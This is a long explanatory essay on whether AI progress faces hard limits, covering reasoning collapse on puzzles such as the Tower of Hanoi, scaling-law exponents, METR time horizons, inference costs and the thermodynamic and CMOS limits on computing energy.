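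Lawsen's other objection concerns the length of the answers. He estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks. He acknowledges that the collapse came with fewer disks than that. He attributes this to models cutting long answers short, and cites an output that ended with a remark about not "making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks the first wrong move usually came around move 40 of 255. An answer that was only cut short would have no wrong moves, so abbreviation can't be the whole explanation.

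Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing all 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Apple's researchers object that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. That is a fair point about how models reason, but a program that solves the puzzle is still good evidence that larger problems don't defeat machines.

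A rerun with a newer model gave some support to both sides. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth without progress. But in River Crossing, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Its worst results came with only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

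*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models, including the newer GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku, graph colouring and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy still fell sharply, often by more than 50%, once puzzles passed a certain size, which varied by task. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

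### How small errors produce a sudden collapse

Utsho and colleagues argue that a system that genuinely follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden drop suggests that it relies on superficial patterns. But their own formula suggests another explanation. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes L moves without a mistake with probability pᴸ. Adding one disk roughly doubles L, so even a constant error rate produces a steep fall:

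| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

The first model's success rate seems to collapse at eight disks and the second's at about twelve, even though individual moves are no harder for either model in a larger puzzle. Cutting the error rate per move to a tenth raises the number of disks at which the collapse happens by three or four.

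*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks randomly relabelled so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as models were asked for more moves, and the decline fitted a build-up of small random errors. But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything. Apple found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with 12. DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed when the researchers turned off random word choice, although that removes only one source of error.

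If accumulated errors cause the collapse, correcting them along the way should postpone it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without long reasoning, in the following way:

1. Each call to the model receives the current position, the previous move and a general strategy, and asks for one move only.
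2. The system throws away answers that are too long or badly formatted, because these are more likely to be wrong.
3. It keeps asking until one move has three more votes than any other.
4. It plays that move and passes the new position to the next call.

The system made no errors. If a single answer is right 99.9% of the time and all wrong answers agree on the same alternative, the chance that the vote picks the wrong move is about (0.001/0.999)³, or one in a billion. A million moves would then all succeed about 99.9% of the time, compared with effectively never without voting. Voting also takes little extra computation on long tasks, because the lead an answer needs to win grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

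The method needs mostly independent errors and a task that somebody has already divided into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so they tested whether a model can carry out a long plan, not whether it can find one. Still, a weaker model got far past the point where stronger ones had collapsed, so the collapse can't have marked a limit on what language models can compute.

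### Fixed work per token

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that language models are limited by the transformer, the neural-network design behind most of them. A transformer performs about N²d operations on an input of N tokens regardless of its content, where d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. Sikka and Sikka found that a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token input, whether it was a request to explain renewable energy or an algebra problem.

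From this they derive a theorem. If a prompt of N tokens contains a task of size n < N that needs on the order of n³ steps or more, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate", because it does too little computation to carry out the task. They rely on the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that some problems can be solved within a larger time budget but not within a sufficiently smaller one. They add that a second model couldn't check the answer, since it has the same time budget.

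But N²d is roughly the work needed to produce one token of output. A model that writes 10,000 tokens repeats this work for each one, and it can use what it has already written to keep track of intermediate results. Similarly, an ordinary processor does limited work in each clock cycle but can run for as many cycles as the job takes.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, for two reasons. The first is that each step still has the same bounded complexity, but this doesn't support their conclusion if a model can divide the task into small enough steps. The second is that reasoning budgets are far too small for many complex tasks. This is true, but it means the limit depends on how many tokens someone is willing to pay for.

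The paper's examples are also weaker than the theorem suggests. The time-hierarchy theorem shows that problems needing more time exist, but not that any particular task is one of them. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, but mathematicians have known faster methods since 1969. For 10-by-10 matrices, n³ is only 1,000, far fewer than the Llama model's 109 billion operations. Another example, listing every possible string of a given length, has an exponentially long answer, so no machine or person could finish it for long strings.

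Tools weaken the argument further, because a model can write a few lines of code and leave the long calculation to an ordinary computer, as Lawsen's test shows. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models together can do more than one, and mention composite systems as a way around the limits. Their result supports only the sensible but modest conclusion that a model can't carry out a long calculation if it has to answer immediately, in a few tokens and without tools.

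Some theorems apply no matter how much a model writes. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove that for any list of models that a computer can generate, correct answers can be assigned to questions so that every model gets at least one wrong. They match each model with a different question and define the correct answer as something other than what that model gives. The same construction works against any list of computer programs. The proof doesn't show how often a model would fail on questions that people actually ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) warns that the practical implications of such proofs need careful discussion.

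### A ceiling from missing information

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes a limit that depends on the task and holds for every model. Let X be the prompt and Y the correct output. H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the amount by which the prompt reduces it. The reliability ceiling is the fraction of the uncertainty that the prompt removes:

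R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Suppose there are eight equally likely answers, and the prompt rules out six. That removes two of the three bits of uncertainty, so the ceiling is two-thirds. The best possible accuracy is lower, at one-half, because a guesser must still choose between the two remaining answers.

The derivation uses the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a message can't add information about its source. If a model's only information about the particular case comes from the prompt, its output can't contain more information about the correct answer than the prompt does, however large the model is.

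Majumdar divides the gap between R* and 1 into two parts. One comes from information that exists but is missing from the prompt, such as a medical test result or the rest of a program's code. Users can close this part by supplying the information or letting the model search for it. The other part is subjective. If readers disagree about which poem is best, no extra information determines a single correct answer. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs have neither part, so their R* is 1.

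The mathematics is sound under these assumptions, but it concerns ambiguity and missing information, not computational difficulty. A large number determines its prime factors, so factoring has a ceiling of 1 even when the number is too large for any existing computer to factor. People with the same information also face the same ceiling. The mathematics therefore gives little support to the claim that harder problems stop machines in particular.

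Majumdar also analyses how errors build up in long outputs. The accumulated error stays bounded when each part of the output depends mainly on nearby parts, as he expects for code, but not when distant parts depend heavily on one another. An ideal checker that corrects the output at intervals reduces the error, much as voting did in the Tower of Hanoi. He also derives a scaling law for training, but only by assuming that certain statistical properties of the tasks follow power laws.

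His evidence for different ceilings comes from existing benchmarks. He compared each benchmark's best score with its saturation index, which is high when the top five models score almost the same. Most writing benchmarks were saturated well below the maximum score, while saturated mathematics benchmarks had nearly perfect top scores. This fits the theory, but it doesn't measure R*. Models with similar training could also get stuck at similar scores, and a later model might do better.

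### Time horizons

Puzzles and benchmark scores don't show how much useful work an AI system can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this by the length of the tasks they complete, mostly in software. It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. AI agents then attempt the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

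Here t is the human working time, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Both horizons refer to human working time, but the AI may take much more or less time.

The gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons shows how failure depends on task length. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its success rate would halve every h minutes, where h is its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes under constant risk. METR's figure was 27 minutes, or 0.09h. METR's use of a logistic curve doesn't explain the difference, because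 a logistic curve with the same slope as the constant-risk curve at the 50% point would give about 0.37h.

Claude Opus 4.5 therefore failed at short tasks more often than a constant risk of failure would predict, and at long tasks less often. Extending the fitted curve to tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon gives a success rate of about 21%, compared with 0.1% under constant risk, though few tasks that long exist to test this.

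One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. If an agent almost always fails some half-hour tasks but reliably completes some day-long ones, its average success rate will fall slowly with length. The agent may also notice and repair some of its mistakes, which is impossible in a puzzle that ends at the first wrong move. Either way, the simple argument that errors compound until long tasks become impossible doesn't fit these results. But someone who needs an 80% success rate could trust this system only with tasks of about half an hour, not five hours.

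METR revised its tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The first four figures below come from that version, and the last two from later measurements:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
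| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (test date) | at least 16 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. This change is small compared with the roughly 200-fold rise between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The horizon's doubling time depends heavily on the period and the data. In January 2026, METR calculated 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Later estimates are longer than 89 days. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 17-fold with a doubling time of 89 days, eightfold with four months, and less than fourfold with 196 days.

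The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and nobody can tell from it whether growth has since sped up or slowed down.

The measured collapses in performance seem to be limits that move as systems improve. Each occurs at the difficulty where a particular system, under particular conditions, makes too many errors for the task. Better models and better error correction have both raised that difficulty, and none of the experiments found a level that later systems couldn't pass. But the experiments don't show that the limit will keep rising at the same speed, and every model in the 2026 puzzle tests still had one.

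## How much computing each improvement costs

Developers have enabled AI systems to handle harder tasks partly by training larger models on more data. Researchers measure the benefit with the loss, which describes how badly a model predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln p over every token in the text, where p is the probability the model gave that token when predicting what came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero.

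The loss of language models falls in a regular way as they grow:

L(N) = A / Nᵅ

L is the loss, and N is the amount of one resource, which can be parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), training data or compute. The formula holds when the other resources aren't in short supply. A is a constant, and the scaling exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as N grows. Researchers find A and α by fitting the formula to models they have trained, so this scaling law is empirical.

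To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply the number of parameters, N, by 2 to the power 1/α. If α is 0.10, the multiplier is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If α is 0.05, it is 2²⁰, or about a million.

| Exponent α | Increase in N that halves the loss | Increase that cuts it to a tenth | Fall in loss from ten times the N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10²⁰ times | 11% |
| 0.10 | 1,024 times | 10¹⁰ times | 21% |
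| 0.34 | 7.7 times | about 870 times | 54% |
| 0.50 | 4 times | 100 times | 68% |

The small exponents come from a 2020 OpenAI study. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) gives them as 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute.

But no model could reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. Almost everyone would finish "The capital of France is" in the same way, but "For lunch I had" could continue in hundreds of ways. A more realistic formula therefore adds an irreducible loss, E:

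L(N) = E + B / Nᵅ

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible, and α is 0.34. Halving the avoidable part, from 0.3 to 0.15, takes only 7.7 times the parameters and lowers the total to 1.85. No increase in N could halve the total, because 1.0 is below the irreducible 1.7. Fitting the simple formula, which omits the irreducible term, to these two models would give an α of about 0.04 instead of 0.34.

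DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study used a formula of this kind. Its exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, and a later reanalysis gave 0.35 and 0.37, according to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024). The exponent for compute is lower because compute must cover both a larger model and more data. If developers split compute optimally between the two, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. Halving the avoidable loss then takes about 90 times the compute, or about 47 times with the reanalysed exponents, both far less than a million times.

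### The case that scaling is unsustainable

Coveney and Succi work in computational science, where researchers routinely judge a method by how fast its error falls as computing increases. The exponent α describes that rate. It is 0.5 for Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling, so ten times the accuracy takes 100 times the compute, and users already find that slow. For language models, Coveney and Succi calculate that the same improvement takes ten billion times the compute if α is 0.1 and 10²⁰ times if α is 0.05. They conclude that making these models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

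Despite the title, they accept that models haven't hit a wall, which they define as the point where the exponent turns negative and extra resources make the model worse. Their argument is about how much computing each improvement takes, and they think the debate over whether a wall exists is comparatively marginal.

The exponents are measured, and the huge multipliers follow from them by arithmetic. Coveney and Succi's explanation for the exponents is a conjecture. They suggest that neural networks learn by turning well-behaved inputs into outputs with many extreme values, and that uncertainty about extreme values shrinks very slowly as data grows. They also cite a result by Calude and Longo that large datasets contain many accidental correlations simply because of their size. These ideas are plausible, but Coveney and Succi don't derive the value 0.1 from them.

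They also concede that the loss is only a "pseudo-metric" of quality. A slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm, and pushing the loss too low can make a model worse. Cutting the loss tenfold, from 2.0 to 0.2, would mean raising the typical probability of the right token from 14% to 82%. Nobody could predict ordinary writing that well, so we can infer little about whether models can become reliable at science from the fact that it would take 10²⁰ times the compute.

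A year later, in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) answered people who say "there is no wall". They agreed that the exponents had stayed positive as models grew by many orders of magnitude, but argued that what counts is how fast the loss falls, and that halving it at α = 0.1 still takes 1,024 times the resources.

They also answer the objection about irreducible loss, which they call the pedestal. Let p be the irreducible share of the loss at the starting size, N = 1. With an exponent of 1/3, the avoidable part shrinks until it equals the pedestal at

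N = ((1 − p) / p)³

The pedestal makes up half the loss at N = 729 if p is 10%, and at about N = 970,000 if p is 1%. Beyond that size it makes up most of the loss, so the total falls slowly even though the underlying exponent is 1/3. Succi and colleagues conclude that today's large models are well inside this slow region, so the larger exponent doesn't help them.

The calculation is correct, but it treats the pedestal as an error that a good method should remove, which is reasonable when a computer solves an equation with an exact answer. If the pedestal is instead the unpredictability of the text itself, a model that reached it would be predicting as well as possible. The remaining distance to that limit keeps shrinking with the exponent of 1/3, even when the total barely changes.

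Succi and colleagues support the small exponents with a theory by Sharma and Kaplan, in which α is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data really varies. The theory involves dividing a d-dimensional space into N small cubes and approximating a smooth function by a simple one inside each. Halving the cubes' width multiplies their number by 2ᵈ but reduces the squared error only 16-fold. In 40 dimensions, this requires about a trillion times as many cubes, and α is 0.1. Succi and colleagues put d at around 100 for language models, which gives an α of 0.04, and they expect even lower exponents for data that doesn't vary smoothly.

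An exponent of 0.34 would correspond to only about 12 dimensions, so the formula can't be used to determine which exponent is relevant. A rival theory fits the larger exponent, 0.34. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) start from the observation that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In their model, doubling a network's width halves the interference and the resulting loss, so the exponent for width is 1. They measured 0.91 in real language models. The number of parameters grows with roughly the second or third power of width, so a width exponent of 0.91 is equivalent to a parameter exponent between 0.3 and 0.45. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that such a match doesn't show that interference is the cause.

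The word "unsustainable" is a judgement under either theory, because neither of Coveney and Succi's papers estimates what a lower loss is worth.

### From loss to capability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether an answer is correct, and a better model raises the probability of getting that token right from 10% to 90%. The loss falls by ln 9 / 1,000, or about 0.0022. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that is a drop of about 0.1%, but the model has gone from nearly useless to fairly dependable at this task.

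*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) fits an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It estimates that 90% accuracy takes about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and 95% takes 5.6 times as much, with later tenfold increases adding very little. But a score that can't exceed 100% has to flatten, whatever happens to the underlying ability. Going from 90% to 95% also halves the number of wrong answers, which seems a good improvement for 5.6 times the compute.

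*Coupled Scaling* (2026) treats such a wall as specific to one task, one resource and one range of budgets. The cause may be temporary, such as a shortage of suitable data, and a different model design may allow improvement to resume. The paper conjectures that progress looks like a staircase, in which new designs make new tasks possible and further scaling then improves performance on them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round the problem of flattening by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind it. For each model and benchmark, the expected score is

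score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A statistical fit estimates all three from the results. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Only the differences between these numbers are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a difference of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

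In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 had an ECI of 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. That 36-point gain is almost twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the compute for the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it grew about 90-fold between those dates. The 2020 exponent of 0.05 implies that this much compute lowers the total loss by only 20%, while the Chinchilla exponents imply that it halves the avoidable part of the loss.

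This is a comparison of two trends, and Epoch's table has no compute figures for these models. Better algorithms and training methods also contributed to the 36-point gain, so compute explains only part of it. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with six a year for models without long reasoning. If training compute grew at a steady rate, much of that difference must come from other sources. The comparison still shows that a 20% fall in loss is a poor guide to how much more a model can do.

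Coveney and Succi present GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as an example of diminishing returns, saying it brought nothing substantial in mathematics or science. OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. Its ECI was nearly nine points above that of the first GPT-4o, so scaling up did improve the model. But o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier, was another five points higher, so there was already a better way to use the compute.

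The ECI rises by a roughly constant amount each year while compute multiplies. But the ECI is a logarithmic scale, like Elo, so each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor.

The index may also overstate progress on ordinary work, because developers can train specifically for benchmarks. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds, needs tasks with checkable answers. Ord thinks this has made benchmarks less representative of everything else (*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays on AI and compute). In November 2026, Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two with the highest ECI (summarized in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*).

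### Better algorithms

Scaling laws describe what happens when developers make one kind of model larger. Researchers also find ways to reach the same result with less compute, and this algorithmic progress adds to the growth in hardware. Estimates of the yearly gain from algorithmic progress include about 3 times, about 6 times, and 16 to 60 times.

The spread matters because the gains multiply. The following table assumes that training compute itself keeps growing fourfold a year:

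| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow 90-fold | Years to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 3.3 | 10 |
| 3 times | 12 times | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 6 times | 24 times | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 16 times | 64 times | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 240 times | 0.8 | 2.5 |

A 90-fold increase in computing halves the avoidable loss under the Chinchilla exponents. Halving the total loss takes a millionfold increase under Coveney and Succi's least favourable exponent, but even that would take less than six years if computing keeps growing on trend and algorithms add a threefold gain each year. Either trend might not last that long, and the supply of chips and electricity may slow the growth in computing.

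Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they measure different things. An estimate can measure how much less compute it takes to reach a given loss, benchmark score or level on a capability index. It also depends on whether the new model may learn from the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, because catching up this way takes much less compute than reaching that level first. Progress also varies with the level of performance. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of matching a score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

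### The cost of longer reasoning

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all of a model's users. Running the model, called inference, costs money every time. This recurring cost matters more with reasoning models because they write thousands of tokens before they answer.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether the price of running agents is growing along with the length of the tasks they complete, and suspects it may be growing faster. He also argues that RL improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer outputs well, so users pay for the improvement again with every task.

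Ord's evidence on RL comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gain from RL training was about half as large, so matching the gain from inference would take 100², or 10,000, times as much RL training. Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards as these kinds of scaling run out.

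Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that harder tasks often need longer outputs but doubts that the added cost will last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of FrontierMath problems right. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

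Epoch also thinks the evidence for the figure of 10,000 is weak, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, there are only a few data points, and later RL methods may be much more efficient. In one comparison, at a far smaller scale, a better method more than doubled the slope. These are good reasons to distrust the exact number, but they don't refute Ord's main point that someone has to pay for long outputs. Epoch also admits that its own trend may overstate the abilities of small distilled models, which tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

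A bill can also be higher because the system did more work. Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates spending more on the same task from taking on larger tasks. Suppose an agent charges $10 for work that would take a person an hour and $400 for work that would take 40 hours, and that people earn $100 an hour. The second bill is 40 times as high, but both are a tenth of the human cost. AI becomes less competitive with people only if that fraction rises. Anyone trying to show that longer reasoning is unsustainable would therefore have to compare its cost with human wages as well as with last year's bill.

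### Cheaper capability, dearer records

Gundlach and colleagues have the most direct data on these prices. They combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gave them the price of a whole test run, which is more informative than the price per token because a reasoning model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. They then estimated how the price of reaching a given score changed over time.

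On GPQA-Diamond it fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On AIME it fell 11.7-fold, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. The summary estimate is a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall.

Some of the decline came from competition between sellers and some from better hardware. To isolate the part due to algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose profit margins should be small because anyone can run them. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME. After they allowed for hardware getting 30% cheaper each year, a decline of about threefold a year remained. This happens to match the low estimate of algorithmic progress in training, although it measures the cost of running models.

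Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even as prices fall. In the paper's example, prices fall tenfold but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much inference, so the record costs ten times as much as before.

The share of progress that came from paying more to run models depends on the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, among models that offered the best value when they came out, scores at a fixed price improved only about half as fast as scores overall. The gap was much smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL had improved math and coding skills without making the models much more expensive to run.

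Suppose a test run at today's record score costs $100. If these trends hold for a year, matching that score will cost between $10 and $20, while setting the new record will cost between $300 and $1,800. Harder problems cost disproportionately more for anyone who wants the best system available, but the extra cost of any particular level of capability doesn't last long. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects the gap between the cost of the frontier and the cost of a fixed capability to persist even if computing capacity runs short, with the frontier getting more expensive and most users moving to smaller models that soon match today's frontier.

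## The least energy a computation can use

The price of a given AI capability has fallen quickly, but it can't keep falling forever if each operation needs a minimum amount of energy. The Landauer limit sets such a minimum for erasing information. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived it in 1961 from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases.

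A system that could be in any of W equally likely microscopic states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The Landauer limit then takes five steps:

1. A memory cell holds one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the cell could be in either of two states.
2. Erasing the bit sets the cell to 0 whatever it held before. Only one state is left, and the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2.
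3. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2.
4. Heat Q released into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T.
5. Therefore Q/T is at least k ln 2, and Q is at least kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, would be enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

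By the formula, a colder computer would use less energy, but refrigeration cancels the saving. A computer at 30 kelvin could release a tenth as much heat per erasure as one at 300 kelvin. Pumping that heat into a room at 300 kelvin takes at least nine times that much energy, so the total is at least the room-temperature limit.

### Computing without erasing

Some operations discard information and others don't. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1, so its input can always be worked out from its output. The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy use for the AND gate but not for the NOT gate.

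A reversible computer would use only operations it could run backwards. It would keep its intermediate results, copy out the final answer, and then undo every step to return its working memory to the starting state. In principle, it could do any calculation this way while releasing arbitrarily little heat.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* uses an example to show what this leaves out. A computer copies data into a memory of all 0s by flipping each bit whose counterpart in the data is 1. Repeating the operation would undo it, so the copying requires no minimum energy. But the blank memory had to be prepared first. Once it is full, the computer must erase something to store new data, which again takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per erased bit. The copying itself also releases heat, which approaches zero only as the copying becomes infinitely slow.

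In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg, who writes about the physical limits of computing, points out that a reversible computer also needs energy to deal with errors, because it has to erase bits that flip by accident. So reversible computing could use far less energy per operation than the Landauer limit for an ordinary computer, but a machine that has to be fast, reliable and reusable would still use some.

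### From bits to arithmetic

AI developers count floating-point operations (FLOP), so the limit on erasures needs converting. Davidson and colleagues do this for numbers stored in eight bits. A multiplication takes in two such numbers, 16 bits in all, and returns one of eight bits, so it discards at least eight bits. They add a little for intermediate steps and round the total to ten erasures. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule by ten gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. Their figure for today's chips is 10¹³ FLOP/J, so efficiency could improve three-millionfold, or by about 6.5 orders of magnitude, before reaching the limit.

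The figure for today's chips holds up if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA gives its Rubin chip a peak speed of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, each chip draws roughly 1.8 kilowatts, which works out at 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J. A whole data centre does slightly worse because its power also runs cooling and networking. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt site imply these efficiencies:

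| Precision | Peak FLOP/s at the site | FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10²⁰ | 7 × 10¹² |
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹² |

An efficiency quoted without its precision can therefore be wrong by almost a factor of ten. These are also peak speeds, and real programs usually reach only a fraction of them.

Ten erasures per operation is the least certain number in the estimate. It comes from comparing a multiplication's inputs with its output, but an ordinary multiplier also discards information at many of the gates in between. If it erased 1,000 bits per operation, the ceiling would drop to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/J, which is still 30,000 times the efficiency of today's chips.

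### The nearer ceiling for present chips

Chipmakers build almost all processors with a technology called CMOS, in which transistors and wires represent information as electric charge. This technology will probably stop improving long before it reaches the Landauer limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate the least energy that one 4-bit operation could take:

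E = QN + CLNV²

The first term is the energy used by the transistors. Q is the energy lost each time one switches, and N is the number of switches per operation. The second term is the energy used by the wires, assuming one wire per switch. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it holds per volt), L is the average length of a wire and V is the voltage.

None of these can shrink freely. Heat would randomly flip a transistor that stored only the Landauer minimum, so Ho and colleagues add one to two orders of magnitude for reliability. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which roughly 30 switch per operation. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000. The capacitance of wires has barely changed in 15 years, and the voltage can't fall much below 0.1 volts before errors cancel the savings. Current leaking through idle transistors matters little.

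Ho and colleagues give each quantity a range and draw values at random many times. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divide by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit operations. NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip when they wrote, performed about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which left room for about a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, or about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. By the same method, the newer Rubin chip leaves room for a 120-fold to 240-fold improvement, depending on the precision.

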